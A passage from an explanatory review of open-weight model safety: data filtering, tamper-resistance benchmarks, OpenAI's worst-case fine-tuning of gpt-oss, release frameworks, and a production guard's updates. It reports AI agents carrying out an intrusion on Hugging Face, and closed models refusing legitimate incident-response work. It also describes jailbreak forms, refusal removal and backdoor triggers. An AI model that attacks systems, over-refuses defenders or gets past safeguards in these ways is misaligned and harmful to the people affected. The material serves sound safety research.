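Filtering is also hard to apply to skills with both good and bad uses. Programmers use the same knowledge to find software flaws whether they want to repair them or exploit them. Casper and colleagues list this overlap in cybersecurity as an open question for data filtering. Tse and colleagues mention early work on a possible workaround, in which the developer trains selected abilities into separate modules and withholds those modules from the public release. So far researchers have shown this only on a small scale.

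Filtering training data seems to work for biology but not for toxicity, which needs no special knowledge. Models trained on text without toxic or harmful material are sometimes easier to jailbreak than models trained on unfiltered text. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise that filtering works better when the unwanted behaviour depends on precise information. A laboratory technique may appear in only a few documents, so a developer can remove it. Rudeness or a readiness to obey doesn't depend on such details, and a model may even need to have seen harmful behaviour to avoid it.

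Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's filtering of biology from gpt-oss's training data was ineffective. They think the details of the filtering method may matter a great deal, and complain that developers rarely publish how much they removed. OpenAI's filter removed roughly half of several biology datasets, and a model could probably learn most of a subject from the half that remains. The stronger filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed every document with two suspicious terms.

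Model size is another possible reason. Casper and colleagues say it's unclear whether larger models, which may learn more from each document, need more thorough filtering. The models in *Deep Ignorance* are far smaller than gpt-oss-120b. Training a small and a large model on the same filtered data would help settle this. Size would be the problem if only the large model learned the hazardous material, and the filter would be the problem if both did.

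O'Brien and colleagues also tried training models on false information about hazardous biology, in addition to filtering out the real information. This hardly helped, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. The false documents may have made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better on multiple-choice questions.

### Why claims of durability differ

Developers of defences often report that their models withstood thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning. According to *TamperBench*, Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers attacked the models, the best defences lasted only several hundred steps. Tse and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Qi and colleagues, which warns that researchers' tests can make safeguards look more durable than they are.

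The number of training steps is a poor measure of an attack's strength. Ten thousand steps with unsuitable data or settings may achieve less than 50 steps with good ones. Suppose one setting in ten defeats a defence. A researcher who tries one setting has a 10% chance of breaking the defence, while one who tries 40 independent settings has a 98.5% chance (1 − 0.9⁴⁰). The two could therefore truthfully report opposite results for the same model.

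*TamperBench* shows how much a defence's results depend on the attack used to test it. The paper tuned the settings of two defences, Booster and a version of TAR, against a deliberately weak attack with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful examples. Tuning lowered the harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 for Booster on Qwen3-8B, and from 0.39 to 0.22 for TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Under a full-strength attack, every defended model scored at least 0.82.

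Reporting only the weak attack could have made Booster look like a near-complete solution. Its result against that attack still has some value for a company that fine-tunes models for its customers, because a few harmful examples might slip into a customer's data, but almost none for open weights, where the attacker chooses the data.

Durability claims also depend on which attacks and question types the tester uses. Representation rerouting looked excellent in Che's prompt tests but poor after fine-tuning. In *Deep Ignorance*, edits to the filtered models' internal representations were surprisingly effective when the models could see all the answer options but failed when they couldn't, which suggests that the attack improved the models' guessing rather than their recall of biology.

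No comparably broad test of filtering exists yet. *TamperBench* covers only defences that make a model refuse. Stephen Casper, one of *Deep Ignorance*'s two lead authors, also worked on *TamperBench* and on Che's study. The best result for any defence against tampering therefore relies on attacks run by the team that built the defence, as TAR's did in 2024. The *Deep Ignorance* team has published its filtered models, so other teams can now attack them.

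## Worst-case tests and the decision to release

After a developer releases an open-weight model, other people make many modified versions of it. Their changes usually remove the model's refusal training, so the developer needs to know what the model could do without it. It can find out through malicious fine-tuning, in which it assumes an attacker with a certain level of skill and funding, trains the model as that attacker would, gives it useful tools, and measures what it can do. The developer has to do this before release, while it can still keep the weights private.

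OpenAI ran a worst-case test before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, developers of other recent open-weight models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, had estimated possible harm from how often the released model refused unsafe prompts. Those refusal rates don't apply to a copy that an attacker has fine-tuned.

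### The attacker OpenAI imagined

OpenAI's researchers imagined a technically skilled attacker with good training software, the means to collect specialist data and a computing budget of millions of dollars. They assumed this attacker could train gpt-oss further but couldn't build an equally capable model from scratch. Training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). At $2 an hour, that would cost $4.2 million, which the attacker might be able to pay. The assumption therefore depends at least as much on the attacker lacking the expertise to build such a model as on the budget.

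The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward. They first rewarded the larger gpt-oss model for complying with unsafe prompts. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, while its general ability stayed about the same. They then trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity.

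OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, also covers AI systems that improve themselves. The researchers left out self-improvement because they thought gpt-oss was far from a dangerous level and that a little more training wouldn't change that. In the other two areas, they wanted to know whether the altered models came near the policy's "High" level. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

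### Biology

For biology, the researchers trained the model to search the web as it reasoned and gave it specialist biology questions. They also gave it practice at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, because early tests had shown that it was furthest behind human experts at this task. The table compares the resulting model with human experts and with three open models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

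| Test | Experts' score | Altered gpt-oss against experts | Altered gpt-oss against other open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions about creating a biological threat | About 20% | Higher | No clear difference |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 80% (the experts' most common answers) | Lower | Similar to Kimi K2 |
| Mistakes in published protocols | 54% | Lower | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
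| Mistakes in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Lower | Clearly better |

The unaltered gpt-oss scored zero on the long questions because it refused to answer them. Testing only that version would have suggested that the model had no capabilities that someone could misuse.

The researchers also compared the altered model with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High. They used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, to approximate what an attacker might get by jailbreaking it. The altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on practical know-how and lower on the other three tests. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, ran four further automated tests with OpenAI, and the two models did about equally well on average. In a wider assessment that included red-teaming by hand, SecureBio found gpt-oss less reliable and less thorough than o3.

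Being below o3 is only modestly reassuring. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes o3 as close to the High threshold because it had beaten the expert scores on three of OpenAI's four biology evaluations, all but the test of published protocols. OpenAI's conclusion about gpt-oss therefore depends heavily on how well a model finds laboratory mistakes, and the altered version still fell far short of the experts at this.

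### Cybersecurity

The cyber training achieved much less. The researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find hidden text. They then tested it on professional-level puzzles and in five simulated computer networks. Its score on the puzzles rose slightly, but no more than chance could explain, and stayed below o3's. No model, including o3, completed a network exercise without hints.

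Removing refusals couldn't improve gpt-oss's results on the cyber tasks because the original model had never refused one. Web access hardly helped either. The altered model didn't try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. Most of its failures had little to do with security; for example, it wasted time on slow commands or gave up on promising approaches too early.

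An attacker can also keep trying. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. Someone searching public code for flaws on his own computer could make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system would probably be noticed first.

General weaknesses held the model back, so its cyber results are weak evidence about later open models. A successor that manages its time better and persists longer could be much more dangerous even without cyber training.

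### What outside reviewers changed

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its methods. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers considered most urgent. It added training on protocol mistakes, which made the simulated attacker stronger, and created the test of unpublished protocols, whose answers the model could not have seen online. It also reported more clearly which failures came from refusals and which from lack of ability. METR says OpenAI also corrected an earlier version of the published-protocol test, which had overstated how well models did, and reran every model.

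The review was narrow. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and it didn't ask METR whether publishing gpt-oss was a good idea. The early results it gave the reviewers came from o4-mini, a closed model. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval for its account of the review. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to an unpublished draft, but METR says its conclusions didn't change.

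METR also asked how OpenAI decides that a model has reached High. OpenAI replied that it considers test results, threats and available safeguards together. When METR asked again, OpenAI said that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't disclose them. Without the thresholds, outsiders can't use the scores in the table to check OpenAI's conclusion. The altered gpt-oss beat the experts' score on one of the four tests, so it would count as High if one test were enough, but not if it had to beat the experts on all four.

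### What the study could not cover

The researchers acknowledge that a real attacker might do better. Their training data was limited and included no previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model only simple tools, whereas other teams have had better results with several agents working together. Most of the biology tests used harmless laboratory problems as a proxy for dangerous work.

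An attacker might also train gpt-oss on the biology texts that OpenAI left out of its original training. The researchers didn't try this, but they doubt it would bring a quick gain, because gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, whose training data OpenAI had not filtered in the same way.

OpenAI also limited the kind of attacker it considered. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains gpt-oss for its own research and publishes the new weights, which someone else then misuses. The study didn't cover this case. It also couldn't test methods invented after August 2025, which people can still apply to their copies of gpt-oss.

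OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even the altered versions were below High in both areas. OpenAI also judged that gpt-oss wouldn't significantly advance what open models could already do in biology. Both findings contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

### Marginal risk depends on the comparison

OpenAI's second finding concerns marginal risk. Researchers rarely have a direct measure of harm, so they usually compare test scores:

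added capability = score of the altered new model − score of the best alternative already available to the attacker

Suppose an altered model scores 62 on a test of dangerous ability. The same 62 can look alarming or harmless.

| Alternative | Its score | Added capability |
|---|---|---|
| A person with a search engine | 40 | 22 |
| The best existing open model, as released | 55 | 7 |
| That open model after the same malicious fine-tuning | 61 | 1 |
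| A closed model that doesn't refuse | 70 | −8 |

The right comparison depends on which models the attacker can use. The last row matters only if the attacker can get past the closed model's safeguards and keep the account long enough to finish. In the biology tests, OpenAI used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, which customers didn't have, so a result below o3 doesn't mean that gpt-oss gave attackers nothing new in biology. In the cyber tests, OpenAI used the customer version of o3 because it refused only 0.7% of the time.

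The comparison with other open models has the opposite bias. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss but not its rivals, and in the main biology tests it let only gpt-oss and its own closed models search the web. This probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to the other open models than it was. To reduce this bias, OpenAI also compared the unaltered gpt-oss, without web access, with the other models. On most tests, at least one rival scored about as high. But OpenAI doesn't know how dangerous the rivals would have become after the same training.

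OpenAI's estimate of the added risk also depended on when it made the comparison. When it began, DeepSeek R1 was the main open model it compared against, and the altered gpt-oss scored about three to five points higher in SecureBio's tests. Before OpenAI finished, Alibaba released Qwen3 Thinking and Moonshot released Kimi K2. OpenAI found both competitive with the altered gpt-oss, so its estimate fell even though gpt-oss hadn't changed. The test of unpublished protocols was an exception. Both the altered and the original gpt-oss clearly beat the other open models on it, so the claim that the added risk is small is weaker for that skill.

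### Small steps and a moving frontier

Suppose a score of 65 is dangerous and the best open model scores 50. Five companies then release models one after another, each scoring three points higher than the last. Each company can truthfully say that its model added little, but the fifth model reaches 65. A careless release also makes the next one easier to justify, because it raises the score that later models are compared with.

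OpenAI's researchers warn of this and recommend also considering absolute risk. For gpt-oss, the High threshold was meant to do that. But as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary*, one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. They found no generally accepted standard for deciding when to publish an advanced model's weights.

How soon open models reach a dangerous level depends partly on how far they trail closed ones. Casper and colleagues cite estimates of 6 to 12 months. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Epoch AI, a research institute, that found a gap of 5 to 22 months depending on the task. In July 2025, OpenAI began treating its closed ChatGPT agent as High in biology. If those lags applied to biology, an open model would match it between January and July 2026 on the first estimate, or between December 2025 and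 May 2027 on the second.

Both estimates are old, and no single number applies to every skill. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model released in 2026, as approaching the performance of the best US models. CBS News reports that its developer, Moonshot, claims it beats some of them at rebuilding software projects. But The Decoder reported that it was far behind leading US models when UK AISI and CAISI compared them.

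The lag between closed and open models helps only if people use the time. Software companies can use a powerful closed model to find and fix flaws before attackers have an open model that can find them too. Preparing for a biological threat takes longer, so a six-month lead may be useful in cybersecurity but almost no help in biology.

### Lower limits for open release

OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight for gpt-oss than in earlier releases because it couldn't intervene once the weights were public. Tse and colleagues start from the same problem but conclude that open-weight models need a lower limit on dangerous capability. They wrote their framework for the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and for Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models.

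To illustrate their argument, suppose 100 people try to misuse a closed model and the provider stops 90 of them. If the same model were open, all 100 might succeed, so a level of ability that was tolerable in the closed model could be too dangerous in the open one.

Tse and colleagues consider four things together: where and how people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do after tampering, and how well society could withstand the harm. A release crosses the limit when the first three create more risk than society can absorb. A model that is too dangerous one year could therefore be acceptable the next if defences had improved. They leave it to judgement how much lower the limit should be for open models, so two developers could follow the framework and reach opposite decisions.

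They call capability tests after malicious fine-tuning "a necessary step for open-weight release" and want auditors to have full access to the weights. Developers should also repeat the affected tests after any important change to the training data, the tools or the form of release. The results then place the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions without safeguards | Publish the weights, with documentation and monitoring |
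| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further measures | Restrict access or release in stages |
| Red | The model crosses a limit for unacceptable harm | Suspend or postpone release |

If people discover only after a model's release that it belongs in the red zone, hosting sites, security teams and others have to limit the damage.

Z.ai's own GLM-5.3 is the framework's example of a staged release. Citing the model's potential for both harmful and legitimate use, Z.ai first gave access to selected security partners, who tested it under controlled conditions. It then opened access more widely through its own service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Z.ai could have stopped the release at any point before publishing the weights. Casper and colleagues also favour staged release because it lets developers watch for unexpected uses and change their safeguards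 or plans in time.

Staging delays an attacker's access to the weights but doesn't make them harder to alter. Anthropic's researchers still got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in most attempts. The security partners may have found and fixed other problems first, but Tse and colleagues don't report the partners' findings or say whether anyone maliciously fine-tuned the model. The case therefore doesn't show that other developers have adopted tests like OpenAI's. The company that released the model also chose this example.

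### The letter and Anthropic's reply

The dispute over open weights became more public in July 2026. Axios reported that Kimi K3's success had alarmed Silicon Valley and that the Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese companies accused of distillation (training a model on another model's answers). On 24 July, a group led by Nvidia and Microsoft published an open letter (Fortune, 2026). It had 77 signatories at first, according to PPC Land, and 235 by 2 August, including OpenAI (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

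Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* argues that open weights increase competition and lower costs, and that they let customers control their data, adapt models and avoid depending on one supplier. The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because developers can't control the weights after release, but they oppose prohibition. They say that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. They also argue that keeping a model closed doesn't make it safe, since it can still be stolen or fail in ways outsiders can't see.

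Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied three days later in an Anthropic post. He denied that Anthropic had ever called for a ban on open-weight models, and agreed with the letter about competition and customers' control. He disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely in both cases. He called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*, and argued that a US ban on Chinese models would achieve little because bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants safety tests instead, which he says would have to be global.

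The two sides therefore disagree more about what happens when a capable model becomes public than about a ban. Both also have money at stake, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells the chips that run open ones.

Researchers needed open weights to discover that fine-tuning reverses unlearning and to test whether filtering the training data is harder to undo. So far this work has been much better at exposing weak safeguards than at producing one that a determined attacker can't remove. The evidence on safeguards therefore supports both the letter's claim that openness helps people find flaws and Amodei's doubt that it necessarily leads to safer models.

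The letter's best example of open models helping defenders is Hugging Face's use of them to investigate a break-in when closed models refused to help. But that is one incident, and nobody has measured whether attackers or defenders gain more overall. The defensive argument is also stronger for software than for biology. A company that learns of a software flaw can often fix it within days, but knowing that a pathogen is dangerous doesn't protect anyone from it.

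A programmer who writes as antirez disagreed with Amodei about where the danger lies. He considers open weights the mildest of AI's risks and expects the first serious incident to happen inside a leading AI company while it tests a new model. The Hugging Face break-in supports part of this, since OpenAI's agents carried it out. But OpenAI could shut down those agents because it was running them, and it would have no such control over other people's copies of a similar model if one were already public.

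### Fine-tuning closed models

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that restricting open weights does not address the main weakness. Many companies let customers fine-tune closed models through a paid service. Qi and colleagues attacked GPT-3.5 through such a service for less than $0.20.

The two kinds of model still differ in risk. The provider of a closed model can inspect a customer's training examples, test the altered model, place a guard in front of it and delete it if something goes wrong. These checks may fail, as they did for GPT-3.5, but the provider can improve them for every later customer. Once an attacker has downloaded an open model, its developer can do none of this. Gomes's point is strongest against companies that sell fine-tuning with few checks while presenting closed weights as sufficient protection.

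He also argues that restrictions would push users towards foreign providers and unmonitored copies. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced chips despite US export controls, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Neither case involved a ban on open weights, so the evidence is indirect. Still, weights are much easier to copy than chips are to smuggle, so a restriction in one country would probably be at least as easy to evade as the chip controls.

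Gomes would rather build controls into the chips that run AI models, under international supervision. This would take years and wouldn't cover the chips people already own. Amodei's global tests have a related weakness, since one developer that refuses to take part can publish a dangerous model for everyone. Amodei thinks even the Chinese government might cooperate to prevent AI-assisted biological weapons, out of self-interest. This is a little more plausible now that Z.ai has helped write a framework that requires worst-case tests, although the framework is voluntary and only one Chinese developer helped write it.

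## What is observed once models and guards are in use

The dispute over open release is partly about what people do with published models. The evidence is thin and comes from model files on sharing sites, forum posts, a vendor's account of its own traffic, and incidents.

### Counting altered models

In May 2026, Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models modified to remove refusals with one popular weight-editing method, up from about 600 in 2024. These figures come from WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report that doesn't state who counted the models or how. It cites NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, only for the separate finding that models altered this way outnumber those altered by other methods on the site. CBS News later reported that a search for the method's name returned more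 than 8,000 results.

A search by name misses altered models that are labelled differently and includes models whose alteration failed. It also counts copies, so a person who alters one model and uploads it in five compressed sizes adds five to the total. Hugging Face may also have grown over the same period, which could explain some of the tenfold rise, but neither news report gives the total number of models on the site.

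Downloads come closer to measuring use, but not by much. Suppose one altered model has 100,000 downloads, mostly by software that fetches a new copy whenever it restarts, and another has 50, one of them by a fraudster who uses it every day. The first looks far more dangerous. An estimate of harm would need something like

harmful acts enabled = harmful requests × share that get a usable answer × share of those that someone acts on × share that would have failed without the model

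Red-teaming estimates the second factor, and comparisons with existing tools help with the last. A count of files gives none of the four.

The count shows that altered models are easy to get. Skilled testers have removed refusals in tampering experiments, and the listings show that many people have already done the same and shared the results. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that altering a model once required a senior specialist but can now be done on a laptop costing about $400.

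Evidence of misuse is anecdotal. According to WXXI News, a person in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack, and a user of a cybercrime forum who wanted help with scam calls received a recommendation for software that removes refusals. These cases show that people with harmful aims are interested in altered models, but not that the models gave correct answers or that anyone acted on them. The chat-room claim also doesn't establish that the AI was an altered open-weight model. Altered models also have legitimate users, including security researchers and police who simulate possible attacks.

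Samuel Hunter, NCITE's director of academic research, worries more about the encouragement altered models give than the information they provide. He describes such models responding cheerfully to a plan for a bomb, and fears the effect on someone with no other social contact. An attack success rate wouldn't capture this, because a judge normally scores how much an answer helps, not how approving its tone is.

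### A guard in daily service

Field evidence is more detailed for one guard than for any altered model. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that the Chinese security company Sangfor deployed on 30 March 2026. Several of the researchers work at Sangfor or interned there, so they are evaluating the company's own product.

Sangfor built its small guard (1.7 billion parameters) from a Qwen3 model, using about 200,000 labelled examples in Chinese and English. The guard labels a request, or a request with its reply, as harmful or harmless and gives a reason. From April to June, the company monitored customers' live traffic and found 15 threats that the guard handled badly. The paper follows six of them. Three were familiar harmful requests in unfamiliar forms (an archaic style of Chinese, role-play and mathematical notation). The other three were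 subjects that the guard had not learned to treat as harmful: false claims about which country a territory belongs to, dangerous safety advice, and help with gambling.

Sangfor's security staff learned of new forms from customers, their own red-teaming, research papers and online forums. New subjects mostly came to light through customers, such as a bank that noticed gambling requests getting through. Sangfor also used software to look for conversations unlike anything in the guard's training data. It represents each conversation as a list of numbers, finds the ten most similar training examples, and computes

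novelty = average of (1 − similarity) over those ten examples

A conversation's score is one minus its average similarity, so an average of 0.9 gives a score of 0.1. The software keeps conversations that score higher than 99% of the training examples do when compared with one another. It then groups similar conversations and passes a group to the staff once it has 30 members. This works for common subjects like gambling. But if only 20 people asked about a very dangerous subject, the software would never alert anyone, and Sangfor would depend on a customer or employee to notice.

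Once the staff confirm a threat, they write a description and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then generate about 4,000 new training examples, half of them harmless, and check the labels. The current guard classifies each example eight times. Sangfor keeps every example that the guard misclassifies even once or is unsure about, along with some of the easy ones. It then trains a new guard, starting from the original Qwen3 model, on all the examples it has kept from this and earlier rounds, so that the new guard can still detect old threats.

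A new version of the guard goes into service if its F1 on the new threat is at least 95% and its F1 on every earlier threat has fallen by no more than five points. If it scores below 90%, the system generates new data. If it scores between 90% and 95%, the guard gets a second stage of training by reinforcement learning. The first and fifth updates needed this second stage.

The table gives F1 for the version just before each update, the updated version and the final version. The last column gives the score for a program that flags everything, calculated from the test set sizes.

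| Update | New threat | Before | After | After all six updates | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Archaic Chinese | 72.7% | 96.7% | 96.2% | 69.8% |
| 2 | False territorial claims | 24.6% | 99.0% | 99.1% | 69.4% |
| 3 | Dangerous safety advice | 70.0% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 82.1% |
| 4 | Help with gambling | 60.0% | 98.6% | 98.2% | 64.2% |
| 5 | Role-play | 87.3% | 98.4% | 97.9% | 79.7% |
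| 6 | Mathematical notation | 68.7% | 97.0% | 97.0% | 62.4% |

Each update mainly improved the guard's performance on the threat it targeted. For example, the first three updates raised the score on gambling only from 52.4% to 60.0%, while the fourth, which targeted gambling, raised it to 98.6%. A guard maintained this way will probably do badly on the next unfamiliar threat until someone notices the threat and updates the guard.

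The updates did little harm to accuracy elsewhere. On six public test sets, the final version scored higher than the original on five, by 0.1 to 3.0 points, and 0.2 points lower on the sixth, OpenAI's moderation set. The largest drop after any single update was also on OpenAI's set, where the score fell four points after the gambling update and recovered most of that after the next. In the fifth update, the second training stage raised the score on role-play from 93.5% to 98.4% but lowered the score on mathematical notation, which the guard hadn't yet learned, from 73.2% to 68.7%.

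F1 doesn't show whether the original guard's mistakes were missed harmful requests or blocked harmless ones. On gambling, the original guard caught only 42.6% of harmful requests and blocked 17.8% of harmless ones. The updated guard caught 98.9% and blocked 1.5%. On role-play, the original guard already caught 97.4% of harmful requests, but it also blocked 66.9% of harmless ones. The updated guard caught 97.7% and blocked 1.7%. Almost all of the improvement on role-play therefore came from blocking fewer harmless requests, although Ming and colleagues present role-play as a threat that got past the guard.

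### How far the Sangfor results reach

The six test sets don't represent ordinary traffic. According to the paper, they consist of harmful requests that the guard let through and harmless ones that it wrongly flagged, plus some harmless cases that the staff wrote. That description can't be complete, because the original guard caught nearly all the harmful role-play requests in the test. Still, Sangfor chose the cases around its guard's failures, and 45% to 70% of each set is harmful. The low starting scores are therefore weak evidence of how often the guard made mistakes in customers' everyday use.

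Three other test sets came from published attacks instead of Sangfor's traffic, one for each of the unfamiliar forms. They contain only harmful requests, so F1 depends on recall alone, and a guard could score 100% by flagging everything. Converted from F1, recall on archaic Chinese rose from 60% before any updates to 89% after all six. It rose from 70% to 94% on role-play and from 56% to 86% on mathematical notation. Since Sangfor did not train on these attacks, the gains are good evidence that the guard learned more than the quirks of Sangfor's own data. But the prompts were fixed, and the guard still missed 14% of those in mathematical notation, so an attacker who can keep trying could well get through.

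The researchers also report that their final guard beat larger open guards on the six threats. Differences in policy explain part of this. A guard will let false territorial claims through if its developer never listed them as a hazard, and Llama Guard 3 8B scored 0.9% on that test. On archaic Chinese, Qwen3Guard-8B scored 93.4% without any update, so a customer could have covered most of Sangfor's first gap by installing it.

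The study's most practical result is that an update took 16 to 24 hours, about two of them human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did it by hand. The automated process dealt with 14 of the 15 threats. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a language with little available text, because the models that write the training examples are weak in such languages, and Sangfor handed it to its staff. The update time is measured from when staff begin to confirm a threat, and the paper doesn't report how long the threats went unnoticed before that. If attackers had been using a technique for ten days before anyone noticed, customers would have been exposed for about eleven days.

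The original guard scored 86% to 94% on several public test sets but did badly on threats in its own traffic. This is similar to the fixed-prompt tests in Young's study, where guards did worse on new prompts than on familiar ones. The Sangfor study also shows that an operator can close a known gap quickly, but it doesn't establish whether attackers changed their methods after an update.

### When safeguards block the defenders

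The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face exposed the opposite failure. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's systems from 9 to 13 July, leaving its staff with more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. The staff wanted to use language models to reconstruct the attack, which meant giving the models a large volume of real attack commands and malicious code.

According to *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face's investigators first used closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked their requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours work that would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data, and the passwords and keys it referred to, inside the company.

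Hugging Face's first account didn't name the closed models. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports from a later account that they were Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which "refused a large part of that work". OpenAI confirms only part of the story, that Hugging Face had already started its investigation with open models when the two companies made contact. Neither of Hugging Face's accounts makes clear whether a guard blocked the requests or the target model refused them.

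This kind of over-refusal is harder to fix than the kind most tests measure, which is refusing harmless questions that contain an alarming word. A careful reader can tell that those questions are harmless. Hugging Face was submitting real attack code, and an attacker who wanted help with that code could have submitted the same text. A better classifier can't tell two identical requests apart, so the provider would need to know who was asking and why.

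An average false positive rate can hide serious disruption to a small group of users. Suppose a provider wrongly blocks 1% of a million harmless requests. If the 10,000 blocks are spread evenly among its customers, most people rephrase and carry on, but if they fall mainly on a few security teams, those teams can't do their work.

GLM-5.2's usefulness here fits CAISI's finding that the model never refused to write exploits when the task stated no malicious purpose. The same willingness would help an attacker. Hugging Face advises defenders to prepare for emergencies by choosing and checking a capable model that they can run themselves. It adds that the episode "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

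One incident can show that safeguards sometimes obstruct urgent defensive work, but not how often they do. Hugging Face doesn't say how many requests failed or how much time it lost before switching models. It also has an interest in open models, since its business depends on people sharing them.

### When the operator must supply the controls

More organisations may soon face choices like Hugging Face's. Nearly six in ten senior executives at large companies plan to use more open-weight models over the next year, according to a Capgemini survey reported in Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* Cost is a major reason. Revolut, a European bank, says its coding costs fell by 90% when it moved 2,000 engineers from closed models to Chinese open-weight ones.

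A company that makes this change also takes over work that the provider used to do. Microsoft and Nvidia published joint guidance on the subject in October 2026. Scovetta (2026) announced it for Microsoft in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*, and Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes it in detail. The guidance sorts the risks into five categories and 30 narrower types. It treats openness as only one influence on risk, alongside the model's purpose and the safeguards around it.

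Suppose a bank downloads a compressed copy of a well-known model from someone other than its developer. Under the guidance, the bank should establish where the file came from before testing how the model behaves. A developer can publish a cryptographic signature that depends on every number in the file, and the bank's software can check the copy against it. The check fails if even one weight has changed. Compression changes the weights, so the bank can't use the developer's signature for the original to verify the compressed copy. Unless whoever compressed the model has signed the new file, the bank should record the file's integrity as an open risk.

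Behavioural tests can't replace this check, because someone may have trained the model to misbehave only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. The security company ProjectDiscovery demonstrated this with an altered open-weight model that handed over a project's passwords and keys when the trigger appeared. If a trigger occurs in one prompt in a million, a test with 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including it. Some model files can also run harmful code when a computer loads them, before the model has answered anything.

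A valid signature proves that the file is the one the signer published, but not that the signer made it safely. Cisco (2026) points out that a publisher's name doesn't necessarily identify everything that went into a model, which may include another company's weights or data.

The bank should then retest the model's safeguards. According to Help Net Security, the guidance warns that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its safeguards without affecting how it performs ordinary tasks. Laboratory tests of fine-tuned and compressed models support this warning.

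Finally, the bank has to add its own guards, restrict who can use the model and how often, and have people oversee it. Microsoft and Nvidia recommend controls that an organisation can update quickly, because retraining and redistributing a model may take too long when a new threat appears. Sangfor's experience supports this advice, since the company replaced a small guard within a day without changing its customers' target models. The bank should also watch for newly reported flaws and for changes at the sites that distribute the model. A provider of a closed model would do this work for all its customers.

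The guidance is sensible, but it isn't evidence that organisations follow it or that those that do have fewer incidents. Both companies also benefit when businesses run open-weight models. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that on 1 December Nvidia released tests and tools based on the same list of risks, and that it expects to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Nvidia would then sell the chips, own the main site for sharing models, and help to write the standards for using them safely.

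### What nobody has measured in the field

Even an operator that sees all its traffic has trouble measuring a guard's recall, because it doesn't know about most of the misses. It could have people label a random sample of the requests the guard allowed, but the sample would have to be large. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and the guard misses a fifth of those, 10,000 allowed requests will contain only about two misses, so finding 20 would mean labelling around 100,000. Sangfor's method of looking for complaints and unusual clusters takes much less work, but it can't be used to calculate a miss rate. Ming and colleagues don't report how many requests the guard handled or what share of ordinary users it blocked.

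For models on private computers, even the number of harmful requests is unknown. The most useful missing figure is how many of those requests pass through a guard at all. Let *g* be that share, and let *A* and *B* be the attack success rates with and without a guard. The overall rate is

*gA* + (1 − *g*)*B*

Suppose harmful requests succeed 5% of the time when they meet a guard (*A*) and 45% of the time when they don't (*B*). If the share that meet a guard (*g*) is 80%, 13% succeed overall. If *g* is only 10%, 41% succeed, and a much better guard that cut *A* to 1% would lower the overall rate only to 40.6%. Laboratory studies have worked hard to measure *A* and *B*, but the value of a better guard depends just as much on *g*.

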